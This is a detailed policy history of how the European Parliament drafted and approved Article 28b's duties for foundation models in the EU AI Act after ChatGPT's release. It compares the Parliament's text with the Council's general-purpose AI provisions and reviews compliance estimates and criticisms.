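# How the European Parliament added foundation models to the AI Act after ChatGPT, December 2022 to May 2023

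## What did the draft AI Act say about general-purpose AI when ChatGPT appeared?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The first draft dealt with particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or scoring borrowers. The European Parliament had not yet settled its version of the law when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes text on almost any subject, on 30 November 2022. Over the following months, Parliament's negotiators wrote separate duties for the makers of foundation models, the large models trained on broad data that products like ChatGPT run on. Two parliamentary committees approved those duties, as Article 28b, on 11 May 2023.

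EU lawmakers had drafted rules for general-purpose AI before ChatGPT was released, though some accounts present the rules as a reaction to it. The Parliament's negotiators had proposed strict rules for some text generators in the spring of 2022, and the member states' governments had finished their text on general-purpose AI before the release.

### How the EU makes a law

The Commission, the EU's executive, writes the proposal. The Parliament and the Council of the EU then amend it separately. Voters elect the Parliament's members (MEPs), while the Council represents the member states' governments. Once both have a position, their negotiators meet with the Commission in closed sessions called trilogues to work out a common text, which the Parliament and the Council must each approve.

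In the Council, a working party of national officials goes through the proposal while the country holding the Council presidency, which rotates every six months, redrafts the text. The member states' ambassadors to the EU then examine the result in a committee called Coreper, and ministers adopt it as the Council's negotiating position, known as the "general approach".

In the European Parliament, a committee's rapporteur drafts the Parliament's position, other MEPs table amendments, and the political groups negotiate compromise amendments to replace them. The committee votes on the text before the full Parliament does. Two committees shared the AI Act, so it had two rapporteurs. Brando Benifei, an Italian from the centre-left S&D group, represented the internal market committee (IMCO), and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal Renew group, represented the civil liberties committee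 (LIBE).

### A law organised by intended use

The Commission sorted AI systems by the harm their use could do. It proposed to ban a few practices, set strict requirements for a defined list of "high-risk" systems, require transparency for some others, and leave the rest alone. Most obligations fell on the providers of high-risk systems, as WSGR Data Advisor, the blog of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, noted in December 2022. A provider is the company or person that develops a system and puts it on the market. Fines could reach €30 million or 6% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher.

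A system could count as high-risk because it was part of a product that already needed an outside safety check under EU law, such as a medical device or a car, or because its use appeared in Annex III, a list attached to the proposal. The Commission's list included recruitment, the assessment of students, credit scoring, the dispatch of ambulances and fire engines, and several kinds of police work. Most entries began with "AI systems intended to be used", and the intention that counted was the provider's, because the proposal defined "intended purpose" as the use that the provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

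This works well enough for a program that ranks job applicants, because the provider knows what the program is for and can find the matching entry in Annex III, choose training data that resemble real applicants, and test how well the program ranks them. The maker of a language model that answers questions, translates and drafts letters has no such specific purpose to work from. An employer may use the model to rank applicants and a bank may use it to assess a borrower, although the maker intended neither use. Read literally, Annex III then does not cover the model.

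Declaring the model high-risk would not have solved the problem, because the requirements also depend on the intended purpose. The draft even defines a system's "performance" as its ability to achieve that purpose, so it is hard to see how a provider could document the performance of a model with no particular purpose.

Another question was who should have to comply. If the law covered only the finished recruitment tool, the duties would fall on the company that built the tool on someone else's model (a downstream provider), which would have to answer for training data it had probably never seen. If the law put all the duties on the model's maker, the maker would have to prepare for every use listed in Annex III, including uses that no customer ever took up.

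### The Council's text: Articles 4a to 4c

The Council addressed general-purpose AI in a new Title IA, which had three articles. Their full text is in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the note that sent the general approach to ministers.

The note defines a general-purpose AI system as one "intended by the provider to perform generally applicable functions". Its examples are image and speech recognition, audio and video generation, pattern detection, question answering and translation. Such a system may be used in many contexts and form part of many other systems, and the definition applies whether the provider sells it or releases it as open-source software. ChatGPT fits this description. The Council's general definition of AI already mentioned "generative AI systems", meaning those that produce content.

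Under Article 4a, general-purpose systems had to meet only the requirements of Article 4b, plus a few provisions that applied to them anyway, such as the Act's bans and transparency rules. This was true even of a pre-trained model that the customer would fine-tune, or train further for its own task.

The main obligations were in Article 4b, which covered general-purpose systems that "may be used" as high-risk systems or as components of them. Their providers would have to meet the high-risk requirements, but only after the Commission had adopted an implementing act, which is secondary legislation that fills in the details of a law. The Commission would have up to 18 months from the Act's entry into force to "specify and adapt" the requirements to general-purpose systems, in light of technical feasibility, the market and the way companies build on one another's systems.

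Because a general-purpose system has no specific intended purpose, the article also provided that any reference to its intended purpose was to mean its possible use as a high-risk system or as part of one. This replaced what the provider had in mind with what others might do with the system. It closed the gap in Annex III, but a language model has almost unlimited possible uses, which is presumably one reason why the Council did not apply the requirements directly.

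Some duties were more concrete, though most would start only with the implementing act. Providers would assess their own compliance without an outside body, keep technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years, and monitor their systems after release. They would also have to cooperate with downstream providers and share the information those providers needed to comply with the Act, subject to protection for trade secrets and intellectual property.

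An implementing act would let the member states "keep the final say" on how the requirements applied, according to the note. Under the procedure that the Council chose, a committee of national representatives votes on the Commission's draft, and the Parliament has no veto. The choice also meant that in December 2022 nobody knew what the high-risk requirements would involve in practice for a model's maker. Among industry associations, Bitkom (2022) objected to leaving such a central question to the administration, and BusinessEurope objected to broad rules for general-purpose AI as such.

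Article 4c exempted a provider from Article 4b if it explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in the instructions or other information that came with the system. A sentence in the terms of use could do this, but the Council required the provider to make the exclusion in good faith. The exclusion would not hold if the provider had sufficient reasons to think that people might misuse the system, and a provider that learned of misuse on the market had to take proportionate measures to stop it. The scope of the exemption would have depended on how authorities read "sufficient reasons". The maker of a chatbot with millions of users would have found it hard to claim the exemption, since some of them would certainly ask the chatbot to assess a job applicant.

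### Which came first

The note is dated 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release. It may have been published later, because it is marked LIMITE, which the Council puts on papers for restricted circulation. The ambassadors in Coreper had already examined the text on 18 November, twelve days before the release, and agreed unanimously to send it to ministers without changes.

Ministers formally adopted the Council's general approach on 6 December, six days after ChatGPT's release, but it would be wrong to infer that the provisions on general-purpose AI were a response to it. The Council's press release of that day (*Council of EU* (2022)) describes these provisions in almost the same words as the November note and does not mention chatbots.

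Work on Title IA had begun even earlier. On 17 May 2022 the working party discussed a French presidency text with a new definition of general-purpose systems that already covered open-source software and tasks such as image and speech recognition, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. By September the Czech presidency was on its third compromise text and revising Article 4b(1) to tailor the requirements, according to the accompanying note from the Council of the EU (2022).

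### The Parliament's proposals on text generators

In the Parliament, *Draft report on the proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament* (Benifei and Tudorache, 2022), dated 20 April 2022, proposed adding certain text generators to Annex III. Its amendment 297 covered systems meant to write complex texts, with little human help, that "would falsely appear" to be a person's genuine work, such as news articles, opinion articles, novels, scripts and scientific articles. A companion entry covered deepfakes, meaning fabricated audio or video of real people.

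In an explanatory statement, the two rapporteurs argued that deepfakes and text generators, which they called "AI authors", could deceive people and should therefore meet the high-risk requirements as well as the transparency rules. They wrote that the draft report contained the points on which they "could easily agree", so at this stage they apparently did not consider the entry difficult.

They were less definite about general-purpose AI. In the statement, they opposed any exemption for it and wanted providers that could not fulfil their obligations, for objective reasons, to be able to agree with users to share the responsibilities. But when MEPs debated the report on 11 May 2022, Tudorache also said that vendors of general-purpose systems "need not worry" and would not have to bear any regulatory burden, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends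 list of systems qualified as 'high risk'*. These positions are hard to reconcile unless Tudorache expected most of the duties to fall on companies that put such systems to high-risk uses. Two members of the centre-right EPP, the largest group, were cautious about the report as a whole. Axel Voss warned against hindering the development of AI and wanted more focus on autonomous systems, and Deirdre Clune wanted some of the definitions reworked.

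MEPs then tabled amendments, including a new version of the text-generator entry from each of the two rapporteurs. Both versions kept the core wording from April, but each added a different exception.

Parltrack, a website that republishes the Parliament's data, lists Amendment 3237 under Tudorache's name, dated 13 June 2022, in *Activities of Dragoş TUDORACHE related to 2021/0106(COD)*. The amendment would have exempted systems from the high-risk rules if they were used only for content that a human reviewed and that a person or company established in the EU was liable or editorially responsible for publishing. For example, the rules would not have covered a system that an EU newspaper used only to write match reports that its editors checked.

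Amendment 3238, in Parltrack's *Activities of Brando BENIFEI related to 2021/0106(COD)*, instead exempted text that is part of an evidently artistic, creative or fictional work. This seems inconsistent with the rest of the entry, which still listed novels and scripts as examples of high-risk output.

It is uncertain whether either version would have covered ChatGPT. A person who types a question into a chatbot knows that a machine is answering, so the text does not "falsely appear" human to that person, though it may well do so to a teacher or newspaper reader who sees it later. The entry also depended on what the provider intended the system for, and OpenAI could have argued that it had not built ChatGPT to pass off text as human. Tudorache's exception, however, would not have helped OpenAI much, since it applied only to systems used exclusively for reviewed content, and a public chatbot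 cannot meet that condition.

These amendments also differed from the Council's Title IA in treating the writing of deceptive text as another use to add to the list, alongside recruitment and credit scoring. They did not address models that other companies build into their own products. At least one MEP did address this issue in amendment 717, from the same June batch, which proposed an explanatory paragraph on suppliers of general-purpose AI systems, according to Parltrack.

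### What the Parliament had not settled by December 2022

The number of amendments was itself an obstacle. MEPs on the two lead committees had tabled more than 3,300, according to Table.Media's *AI Regulation* (2022). The committees examined them jointly in a 59-minute meeting on 30 June 2022, according to the European Parliament's official minutes, *ΠΡΑΚΤΙΚΑ* (2022).

Half a year later the Parliament still had no position, so the trilogues could not begin. In its November note, the Council of the EU put the committee vote in the first quarter of 2023. Wilson Sonsini's lawyers, writing after 6 December, expected a vote in the first half of 2023 and counted more than 3,000 amendments still under debate. They noted that ChatGPT had attracted millions of users and wondered how it would affect the negotiations.

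MEPs had not yet decided whether the maker of a general-purpose AI model should have duties of its own or whether the company that put the model to a high-risk use should have them all. If the maker was to have duties, MEPs could follow the Council and let the Commission decide what they were, or write the requirements into the law themselves. They had not settled the entry on text generators either. One version from April had no exception, and two from June had different exceptions. The rapporteurs returned to this entry in February 2023.

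## How did MEPs get from their first response to the vote of 11 May 2023?

In early February 2023, the rapporteurs were still treating AI-written text as an entry on the list of high-risk uses. By the end of April they had deleted that entry, and the political groups had agreed on separate duties for foundation models. Because Parliament negotiated in private, much of what is known about the drafts comes from journalists and law firms that saw copies.

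### February: text that could pass for human writing

On Monday 6 February, Benifei and Tudorache circulated a compromise version of Annex III. It listed as high-risk any AI-generated text that a reader could mistake for human writing, according to PYMNTS, a payments news site relaying a report by the EU news outlet Euractiv. The rapporteurs had proposed almost the same entry in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release, although PYMNTS described it as a category added to cover systems like ChatGPT.

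*A Preview into the European Parliament's Position on the EU's AI Act* (2023), published on Inside Privacy by the law firm Covington, quoted the entry in full from a draft dated 15 February. The core wording had not changed since 2022, and the examples still included novels and scripts. The rapporteurs had proposed two exceptions in June 2022. The draft kept Tudorache's, for human-reviewed content, but no longer required the person or company responsible for publishing the content to be established in the EU. Benifei had wanted an exception for evidently artistic or fictional text, but the draft included an exception for such work only in the companion entry on deepfakes.

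The rapporteurs also proposed a filter for the whole of Annex III. A system on the list would count as high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, so some text generators on the list might have escaped the requirements.

Critics nevertheless took the entry to cover chatbots in general. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued in *ChatGPT Amendment Shows the EU Is Regulating by Outrage* (2023) that it would impose expensive compliance on harmless tools, including the writing assistant Grammarly and GitHub Copilot, which generates program code. These examples are doubtful, because Grammarly mostly corrects text that its user has already written, and program code does not much resemble the news articles and novels that the entry describes. The think tank's stronger point was that an AI system may harmlessly write part of a novel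 but should not invent content for a scientific journal. The entry named both novels and scientific articles without distinguishing between them.

Helberger and Diakopoulos (2023), academics in Amsterdam and at Northwestern University in the United States, wanted the law instead to reach the makers of these systems earlier and more broadly. Their essay, *ChatGPT and the AI Act*, objected that the entry treated lack of authenticity as the main danger of generative AI and left out privacy, factual mistakes, overreliance on the system's advice and cybersecurity. It also criticised the Council's text. If the high-risk duties took effect only once somebody used a model in a high-risk area, it argued, flaws in the training data would already have spread to many applications. But if every generative system counted as high-risk because somebody might use it that way, the law would regulate too much.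 The essay proposed a separate category for general-purpose AI with its own obligations, and suggested that providers of very large models should regularly monitor risks to society, as the EU's Digital Services Act already required of the largest online platforms. MEPs came close to the first proposal in April, though that does not show that the essay persuaded them.

Coulter and Mukherjee later reported in *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI* that Tudorache himself had told Reuters in February that generative AI was "not going to be covered" in depth by the law, although he had just circulated an entry on text generators. He may have regarded the entry as a rule about deceptive text and left the models themselves for another law.

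The rapporteurs had invited the shadow rapporteurs, who negotiate for the other political groups, to a five-hour meeting in Strasbourg on 15 February. At that point the committees planned to vote in March, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). But the meeting produced no overall agreement, and on 24 February the rapporteurs sent out revised versions of almost all their compromise amendments.

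Bertuzzi (2023) reported in *AI Act* that one revision by the rapporteurs removed a duty for AI developers to check that they had obtained their training data legally. The duty would have affected the makers of large language models, who collect huge amounts of text from the internet. According to a note in the margin, the law's preamble would instead require data collection to respect trade secrets, intellectual property and data protection rules. This was a considerable retreat, since a preamble helps courts interpret an EU law but does not create duties by itself. MEPs returned to copyright in April, in a different form.

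### March: duties for all general-purpose AI

On 14 March, the day OpenAI released GPT-4, the rapporteurs presented a proposal on general-purpose AI. Meyer (2023), in *Regulators are coming for OpenAI*, summarised it from Euractiv's report. Providers would have to submit their systems to external audits of performance, predictability, safety and interpretability (how well people can understand why a system produces its answers). They would also have to document the risks they could not mitigate, and look for and reduce biases in their training data. A company that distributed or deployed such a system and substantially modified it would count as the provider of a high-risk system and take on the same duties. Meyer presumed this would include Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner.

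Meyer also thought that the Parliament and the Council roughly agreed. They shared a general aim, but the Council had left the requirements for the Commission to decide later, whereas the rapporteurs wanted to write them into the law.

MEPs had previously proposed to regulate general-purpose systems only when somebody built them into a high-risk system. At around this time, according to Covington's lawyers on Inside Privacy, their approach also changed so that some of the high-risk requirements would apply to standalone general-purpose systems. The provider of a public chatbot would therefore have had duties before any employer or bank used it.

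The rapporteurs defined general-purpose AI as a system "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Data Protection Report's *The AI Act* (2023) shows that the text the committees approved in May defines a foundation model in almost the same words. The main difference is that "model" replaces "system". The May text redefined "general-purpose AI system" more loosely, as a system that people can use and adapt for purposes its maker did not specifically design it for.

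The rapporteurs had already proposed duties for the same technology in March, so the rules on foundation models were less new than their name suggests. In April, the rapporteurs distinguished the trained model from the products that companies build on it. Under the March wording, a firm that built its own chatbot on GPT-4 could have been offering a general-purpose AI system, just as OpenAI was. The later wording would make OpenAI the provider of the foundation model, though the firm's chatbot might still be a general-purpose system.

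Tudorache was already using the newer term in March, when he promised rules for general-purpose AI and for "foundational models in particular", according to AFP's *ChatGPT shakes up European Union's plans to regulate artificial intelligence* (2023), published on 22 March. By then the negotiators had discussed 14 sets of compromise amendments, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs hold more meetings to reach common position on artificial intelligence legislation* (2023).

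After a meeting on 29 March, MEPs seemed close to finishing. Mangin reported in *'AI Act', MEPs fine-tune their position ahead of a vote* that the groups had found compromises on most points, including the definition of AI, although rapid changes in the technology were complicating their work. The committees were to vote on 26 April and the full Parliament on 31 May.

### 17 April: an open letter and a copyright proposal

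In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit backed by Elon Musk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of powerful AI. Parliament's negotiators rejected such a pause, according to Table.Media's *Parliament to add general-purpose AI to AI Act* (13 April 2023). On 17 April, twelve MEPs working on the AI Act published their own letter.

They presented it as a call to action from the European Parliament (2023), though only the twelve had signed it. The twelve were the two rapporteurs, eight shadow rapporteurs, and two MEPs who had written other committees' opinions. They came from five political groups: the EPP, S&D, Renew, the Greens, and the conservative and nationalist ECR. Nobody signed for The Left or the far-right Identity and Democracy group (ID).

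The MEPs shared some of the institute's concerns but disagreed with its "more alarmist statements". They agreed with what they took to be its core message, that the rapid evolution of powerful AI required significant political attention. They called on European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and US President Joe Biden to convene a global summit on AI to agree on preliminary principles for developing, controlling and deploying very powerful systems. They also asked companies to be more open with regulators and to keep control over the AI they were building.

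The important passage for the AI Act committed the MEPs to writing rules "specifically tailored to foundation models". They explained that the Act covered specific high-risk uses and needed a complementary set of rules for powerful general-purpose systems that people could easily adapt to many purposes. Axel Voss and Deirdre Clune of the EPP, who had been cautious about the rapporteurs' report a year earlier, signed. So at least some negotiators from each of the five groups had publicly accepted special rules for these models before the new draft was circulated on 20 April.

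The letter also promised these rules "within the framework of the AI Act". Some MEPs would have preferred a separate law on general-purpose AI instead, according to Mangin in *European Parliament political groups agree on a common position on future legislation*.

The letter did not mention copyright, but on the same day the rapporteurs proposed that companies with generative AI systems be required to disclose any copyrighted material they had used for training. This account comes from Coulter and Mukherjee, who spoke to four anonymous sources present at the meetings. The proposal won support across the parties.

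Voss wanted to go further and make companies ask rights holders for permission before using their work. The other negotiators rejected this as too restrictive and likely to hold back a young industry. A permission rule would have let a photographer or publisher refuse, whereas disclosure would only help them find out whether a company had used their work. Whether that use was legal would still depend on existing copyright law. Even so, the information would have been useful to them in 2023, when OpenAI was refusing to share details of its training data and Getty Images was suing over the use of its photographs to train the image generator Stable Diffusion.

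Coulter and Mukherjee wrote that a small group of politicians had worked out the legislation "over just 11 days", counting from 17 April to the deal of 27 April. The 11-day timeline fits the copyright clause well, since accounts of the earlier drafts mention no similar disclosure duty. It fits the other rules less well, because the rapporteurs had presented audits, risk documentation and checks for bias a month before.

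### A postponed vote and a new category

The negotiators were supposed to confirm a political agreement on 19 April, but the rapporteurs cancelled the meeting and held a technical one instead. It dealt with general-purpose AI, according to Euractiv's *AI Act* (2023). The committees postponed their vote from 26 April to 11 May. Negotiators told Table.Media more generally that too many technical details were still open. Agence Europe's *AI Act, emergence of new artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT* also linked the delay to new AI systems, which had led MEPs to reconsider their plans.

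ChatGPT was probably only one of the reasons the Parliament was late. The committees had already missed their March date, and in February and March the groups were also negotiating over banned practices, the role of a new EU office for AI and the duties of companies that use high-risk systems. However, the reports mostly agree that general-purpose AI was the main reason for the April postponement.

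The revised text that circulated on 20 April separated foundation models from general-purpose AI and set stricter rules for foundation models. Six days later, Table.Media reported that the rapporteurs had deleted the corresponding entry from Annex III, so that general-purpose systems would not be classed as high-risk simply for being general-purpose. It cited people in the negotiations and gave no reason for the deletion.

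Svenja Hahn, a German liberal negotiating for Renew, told Reuters that people inside and outside the Parliament had called for ChatGPT to be banned or classified as high-risk. She called the final compromise "innovation-friendly" because it avoided the high-risk label and instead set transparency and quality requirements. These requirements had presumably also made the high-risk entry look less necessary.

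The foundation-model duties did not fully replace the February entry. Suppose a company builds a tool for writing fake news articles on a model it licenses from somebody else. Under the February entry, that company would have been the provider of a high-risk system if the tool met the significant-risk test, whereas the foundation-model duties fell mainly on the model's maker. Some deceptive tools could still have been high-risk, because MEPs added AI systems meant to influence voters in political campaigns to the high-risk list.

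### The deal of 27 April

The political groups reached a provisional agreement on 27 April. Euractiv's *MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act* reported that the negotiators confirmed the previous week's stricter obligations for foundation models and made one significant late change. Companies would have to design and develop generative AI models in accordance with EU law and fundamental rights, including freedom of expression.

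Tudorache told Reuters the next day that he was "positively surprised" by how easily the groups had converged on these models. The groups found it much harder to agree on police and surveillance uses of AI, and bargained over them until the last moment. A ban on AI tools for the general monitoring of private communications had been suggested two weeks earlier. The EPP, which has a strong law-and-order wing, opposed the ban, and the other groups dropped it.

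In exchange, the centre-right accepted tighter limits on biometric identification (recognising people by their faces or other physical features). The draft had banned only real-time identification. The deal extended the ban to recorded material, except for serious crimes where a judge had approved the search beforehand.

Other groups won changes to the high-risk list. The centre-left got it to cover the recommender systems that choose what users see on very large online platforms. At the Greens' request, AI that manages critical infrastructure, such as energy grids, would count as high-risk if it posed a severe environmental risk. The filter for significant risk stayed in the text.

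To protect the bargain, the groups agreed not to table alternative amendments. A Parliament official told Euractiv that all of them would have to support the compromise. As an exception, the EPP could still try to change the ban on biometric searches of recorded material, but it promised not to make its support for the whole law depend on the result. The reports contain no evidence that any group traded foundation models directly against biometrics. But the pact protected the foundation-model rules, because a group that disliked them could not try to change them without breaking the wider deal.

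"We are waiting to see if the deal holds until [the committee vote]," a person close to the talks told Reuters. But on the eve of the vote, Benifei expected a large majority and few changes, according to Agence Europe's *Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei confident of support from European Parliament*.

### The vote of 11 May

The committees first held a separate vote on the disputed ban on biometric identification. They confirmed it by 58 votes to 10, with 36 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council*. The rapporteurs had warned that the result could be close. The EPP lost, but the deal held, and most EPP members went on to support the report as a whole.

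The sources differ by one vote on the final result. The press release, the European Parliament's *AI Act*, gives 84 votes in favour, 7 against and 12 abstentions, and Agence Europe printed the same figures. The official list of names, the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023), has only 83 in favour, as does Table.Media's report of 12 May. The list is the better evidence because it names every MEP who voted, though it does not explain the difference. It gives the following result by political group:

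| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPP (centre-right) | 26 | 2 | 1 |
| S&D (centre-left) | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Renew (liberal) | 14 | 0 | 3 |
| Greens/EFA | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| ID (far right) | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| ECR (conservative and nationalist) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| The Left | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Non-attached members | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 83 | 7 | 12 |

MEPs from the EPP, S&D, Renew and the Greens cast 74 of the 83 votes in favour. The Left was the only group in which nobody voted for the text. Hahn said that the negotiations had forced conservative and left-wing MEPs to compromise, according to Insurance Journal's *Legislation to Govern AI Takes Another Step in Europe* (2023).

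The published roll call covers only the final vote on the whole report. An MEP who abstained or voted against it may have objected to the biometric rules, the duties for foundation models or something else, so the figures don't reliably show what each group thought of Article 28b.

In June the full Parliament adopted its amendments by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

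## What did Article 28b require, and how much of it became law?

The full Parliament adopted Article 28b on 14 June 2023, five weeks after the committee vote. The article gave every provider of a foundation model seven duties and added three more for generative AI. About half of these ten duties are in the final AI Act in some form, and two of those apply only to the most powerful models.

### Which models the article covered

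The European Parliament's adopted text defined a foundation model by its broad training data and its adaptability to many tasks. Recital 60e, one of the explanatory paragraphs in the preamble, added that companies can reuse such a model in countless other systems. Recital 60g excluded pre-trained models with a narrower set of applications, on the ground that they are easier to interpret and their behaviour is less unpredictable.

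The definition of a foundation model had no threshold for size, computing power or number of users. MEPs defined "large training runs" as the production of a powerful model with computing resources above a very high threshold, but no duty in Article 28b depended on the term. A university that released a modest general-purpose language model could therefore have had the same duties as OpenAI.

Providers had to comply before they put a model on the market or into service. This applied whether customers received the model itself, bought a product that contained it, or used it through an API, which lets their software send requests to a model on the provider's computers.

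### Seven duties for every provider

Providers had to identify reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They had to reduce these risks before and during development, and document the ones they could not remove. For example, the maker of a chatbot would have had to consider that people might use it to produce election propaganda, even if its terms of use banned this.

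Providers could train models only on datasets that were subject to data governance, which included checking whether the sources were suitable and whether the data contained biases.

The model had to reach "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity throughout its life. Corrigibility, a term from AI safety research, is how readily people can correct a model or switch it off without the model resisting. Article 28b defined neither corrigibility nor interpretability. In 2023 nobody could fully explain a large language model's answers, so compliance would have depended largely on what the authorities accepted as appropriate. Providers had to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, which suggests they would have had to use the best available methods rather than achieve full interpretability.

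Providers had to use technical standards to reduce energy consumption and waste, but only after the EU had published those standards. They also had to design their models with ways to measure and log the energy and resources used.

The remaining duties concerned paperwork. Providers had to write extensive technical documentation and intelligible instructions for downstream providers, and keep the documentation available to the authorities for ten years. They needed a quality management system, meaning internal procedures for ensuring and recording compliance, though they could experiment with how they set it up. They also had to register each model in an EU database. The entry would have described the data sources, the computing power and training time, the test results, and any risks the provider could not mitigate, and why.

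### Three more duties for generative AI

MEPs defined generative AI as systems "specifically intended to generate" content such as complex text, images, audio or video, with varying levels of autonomy. The extra duties applied to providers whose foundation models were used in such systems, and to companies that adapted someone else's model into a generative AI system.

These providers had to follow the transparency rule in Article 52(1), which in the Commission's proposal required telling people that they are interacting with an AI system. Recital 60g gave a slightly different aim, to make clear that an AI system had generated the content. A notice to a chatbot's user does not label the text for later readers.

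Providers also had to build in adequate safeguards against content that breaks EU law, without harming freedom of expression. The safeguards had to be in line with the state of the art, so a single illegal answer would not necessarily have been a violation.

The copyright clause, which the rapporteurs had first proposed in April, required providers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their use of copyrighted training data. This would have been awkward to apply. Copyright in Europe arises without registration and covers much of the text on the internet, so a provider would have had to check the status of an enormous number of pages or describe nearly everything it had used. It is also unclear what a company that only specialised an existing model would have had to disclose, since it might never have seen the original training data.

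### Self-assessment, open source and fines

MEPs wrote in recital 60g that these duties did not make foundation models high-risk systems. They justified special rules by citing the models' complexity and unexpected impact, and downstream providers' lack of control over how a model is developed. The duties were meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights without classifying the models as high-risk, a category whose requirements depend on a system's intended purpose. This also spared providers the formal conformity assessment that high-risk systems must pass before sale. A recruitment tool built on a foundation model could still be high-risk.

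Providers would largely assess their own models because MEPs thought that expertise in conformity assessment was lacking for foundation models and that outside auditing methods were still under development (Recital 60h). MEPs also pointed to techniques that companies were already using, such as red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The rapporteurs' March proposal had required external audits, whereas Article 28b mentioned independent experts only as an example of an appropriate method. Most providers of high-risk systems would also have assessed themselves.

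The Parliament exempted many free and open-source AI components from the Act but expressly excluded foundation models from this exemption. Under recital 12b, however, making open-source components available on open repositories should not count as placing them on the market. The duties in Article 28b had to be met before a model went on the market or into service, so a research group that uploaded a model free of charge could have argued that the duties never applied to it. This conflict between the recital and the article would probably have caused disputes.

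National authorities could have fined providers up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher. The maximum for banned practices would have been €40 million or 7%. Companies could not have passed a fine on to a supplier or customer by contract.

### Example: a recruitment tool built on a large firm's model

Suppose a start-up builds a tool that ranks job applicants and sells it to employers. The tool uses a large firm's language model through an API.

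Under the Council's text, the start-up would be the provider of a high-risk system, because Annex III lists recruitment, and would have to meet the full requirements. The large firm would have to meet only the version of those requirements that the Commission later set in an implementing act, and to share the information that the start-up needed. If the large firm excluded all high-risk uses in its terms of use, and did so in good faith, it would have neither duty, and the start-up would breach those terms by offering the tool.

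Under the Parliament's text, the start-up would again have to meet the high-risk requirements if the tool posed a significant risk. But the large firm would have to comply with Article 28b before its first customer signed up, even if its terms excluded use in recruitment. It would have to give the start-up documentation and the technical access or other help that the start-up needed to comply. The two companies would put the details in a written agreement that protected trade secrets.

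According to recital 60f, this cooperation should last as long as the API service does. The large firm could end the cooperation by handing over the trained model with extensive information about the data, or by restricting the service so that the start-up could comply without help. The Parliament also added Article 28a against unfair contracts. For example, if the large firm imposed a take-it-or-leave-it term excluding its liability for gross negligence, the term would not bind the start-up.

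The start-up could test on its own whether the tool ranked older applicants unfairly, but it could not inspect the data behind the model. Under either text, it would depend on the large firm for help with the data. The Parliament's version gave the start-up a stronger claim to this help but did not lighten its duties. The employer would also have duties, including human oversight and assessing the tool's effect on fundamental rights.

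### How close were providers to complying in June 2023?

The day after the plenary vote, researchers at Stanford University published a first estimate of compliance, *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023). They identified 22 requirements for foundation-model providers in the Parliament's text and selected 12 that they could assess from public information. They graded ten providers, each on its main model, from 0 to 4 on each of the 12 requirements, for a maximum score of 48. Two of the researchers graded independently and agreed fairly well, at 0.74 on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

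BLOOM, an open model from Hugging Face and the BigScience project, came first with 36 points, according to Tech Brew (2023). Google's PaLM 2 had 27, OpenAI's GPT-4 had 25 and Meta's LLaMA had 21. Anthropic, AI21 Labs and the German company Aleph Alpha each scored below 25%, or fewer than 12 points.

Most providers did badly on copyright, energy, risk mitigation and testing. None of the ten both described the risks it had not mitigated and explained why it had not mitigated them, as the registration duty would have required. Open models did better than closed ones on disclosing data and computing resources, where the research group EleutherAI received 19 of 20 points, but worse on deployment, where the closed model PaLM 2 received 11 of 12.

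The scores measure what companies had published, so they are not a reliable measure of who would have broken the law. A firm that tested its model thoroughly but kept the results private would score poorly, even though Article 28b required some documents only for authorities and customers. The researchers also left out several of the most demanding requirements because they could not judge them from outside, so the scores understate how hard full compliance would have been.

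Bommasani and colleagues still considered the 12 requirements feasible. A provider that matched the better of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's scores on each requirement would get 42 out of 48 points. This supports their view but does not prove it, since their results also suggest that one provider may find it hard to combine the strengths of open and closed releases.

### Too vague, too heavy or too narrow?

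The word "appropriate" occurs six times in the first three duties. The Stanford researchers had to write their own grading scheme because the text did not make clear how authorities would interpret the obligations. For instance, it required providers to describe their model's performance without specifying which aspects mattered. The Parliament optimistically expected technical standards to supply much of this detail, but the EU later postponed the high-risk rules partly because standards were delayed.

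Another objection was that the same duties applied to very different models. *The EU AI Act needs a definition of high-risk foundation models*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, called for a separate category for riskier models. Extensive testing and a quality management system would have taken up a far larger share of a small laboratory's budget than of Google's. The authorities might have accepted less testing for a small model as "appropriate", but the laboratory could not have known in advance whether they would.

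Others thought the text covered too little. The Stanford researchers wanted providers to disclose how people used their models, for example for medical advice, and suggested limiting this requirement to the most influential providers to avoid overburdening smaller companies. Article 28b also did not require providers to report serious incidents after release or undergo an outside audit. A threshold could have addressed both kinds of criticism by allowing stricter duties for a few large models and lighter ones for the rest.

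### What the final law kept

The negotiators moved in this direction during the trilogues. According to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), the Council's Spanish presidency proposed on 7 November 2023 that the Commission enforce certain duties for foundation models and that "high-impact" models undergo adversarial testing. Parliament and Council reached a political agreement that December.

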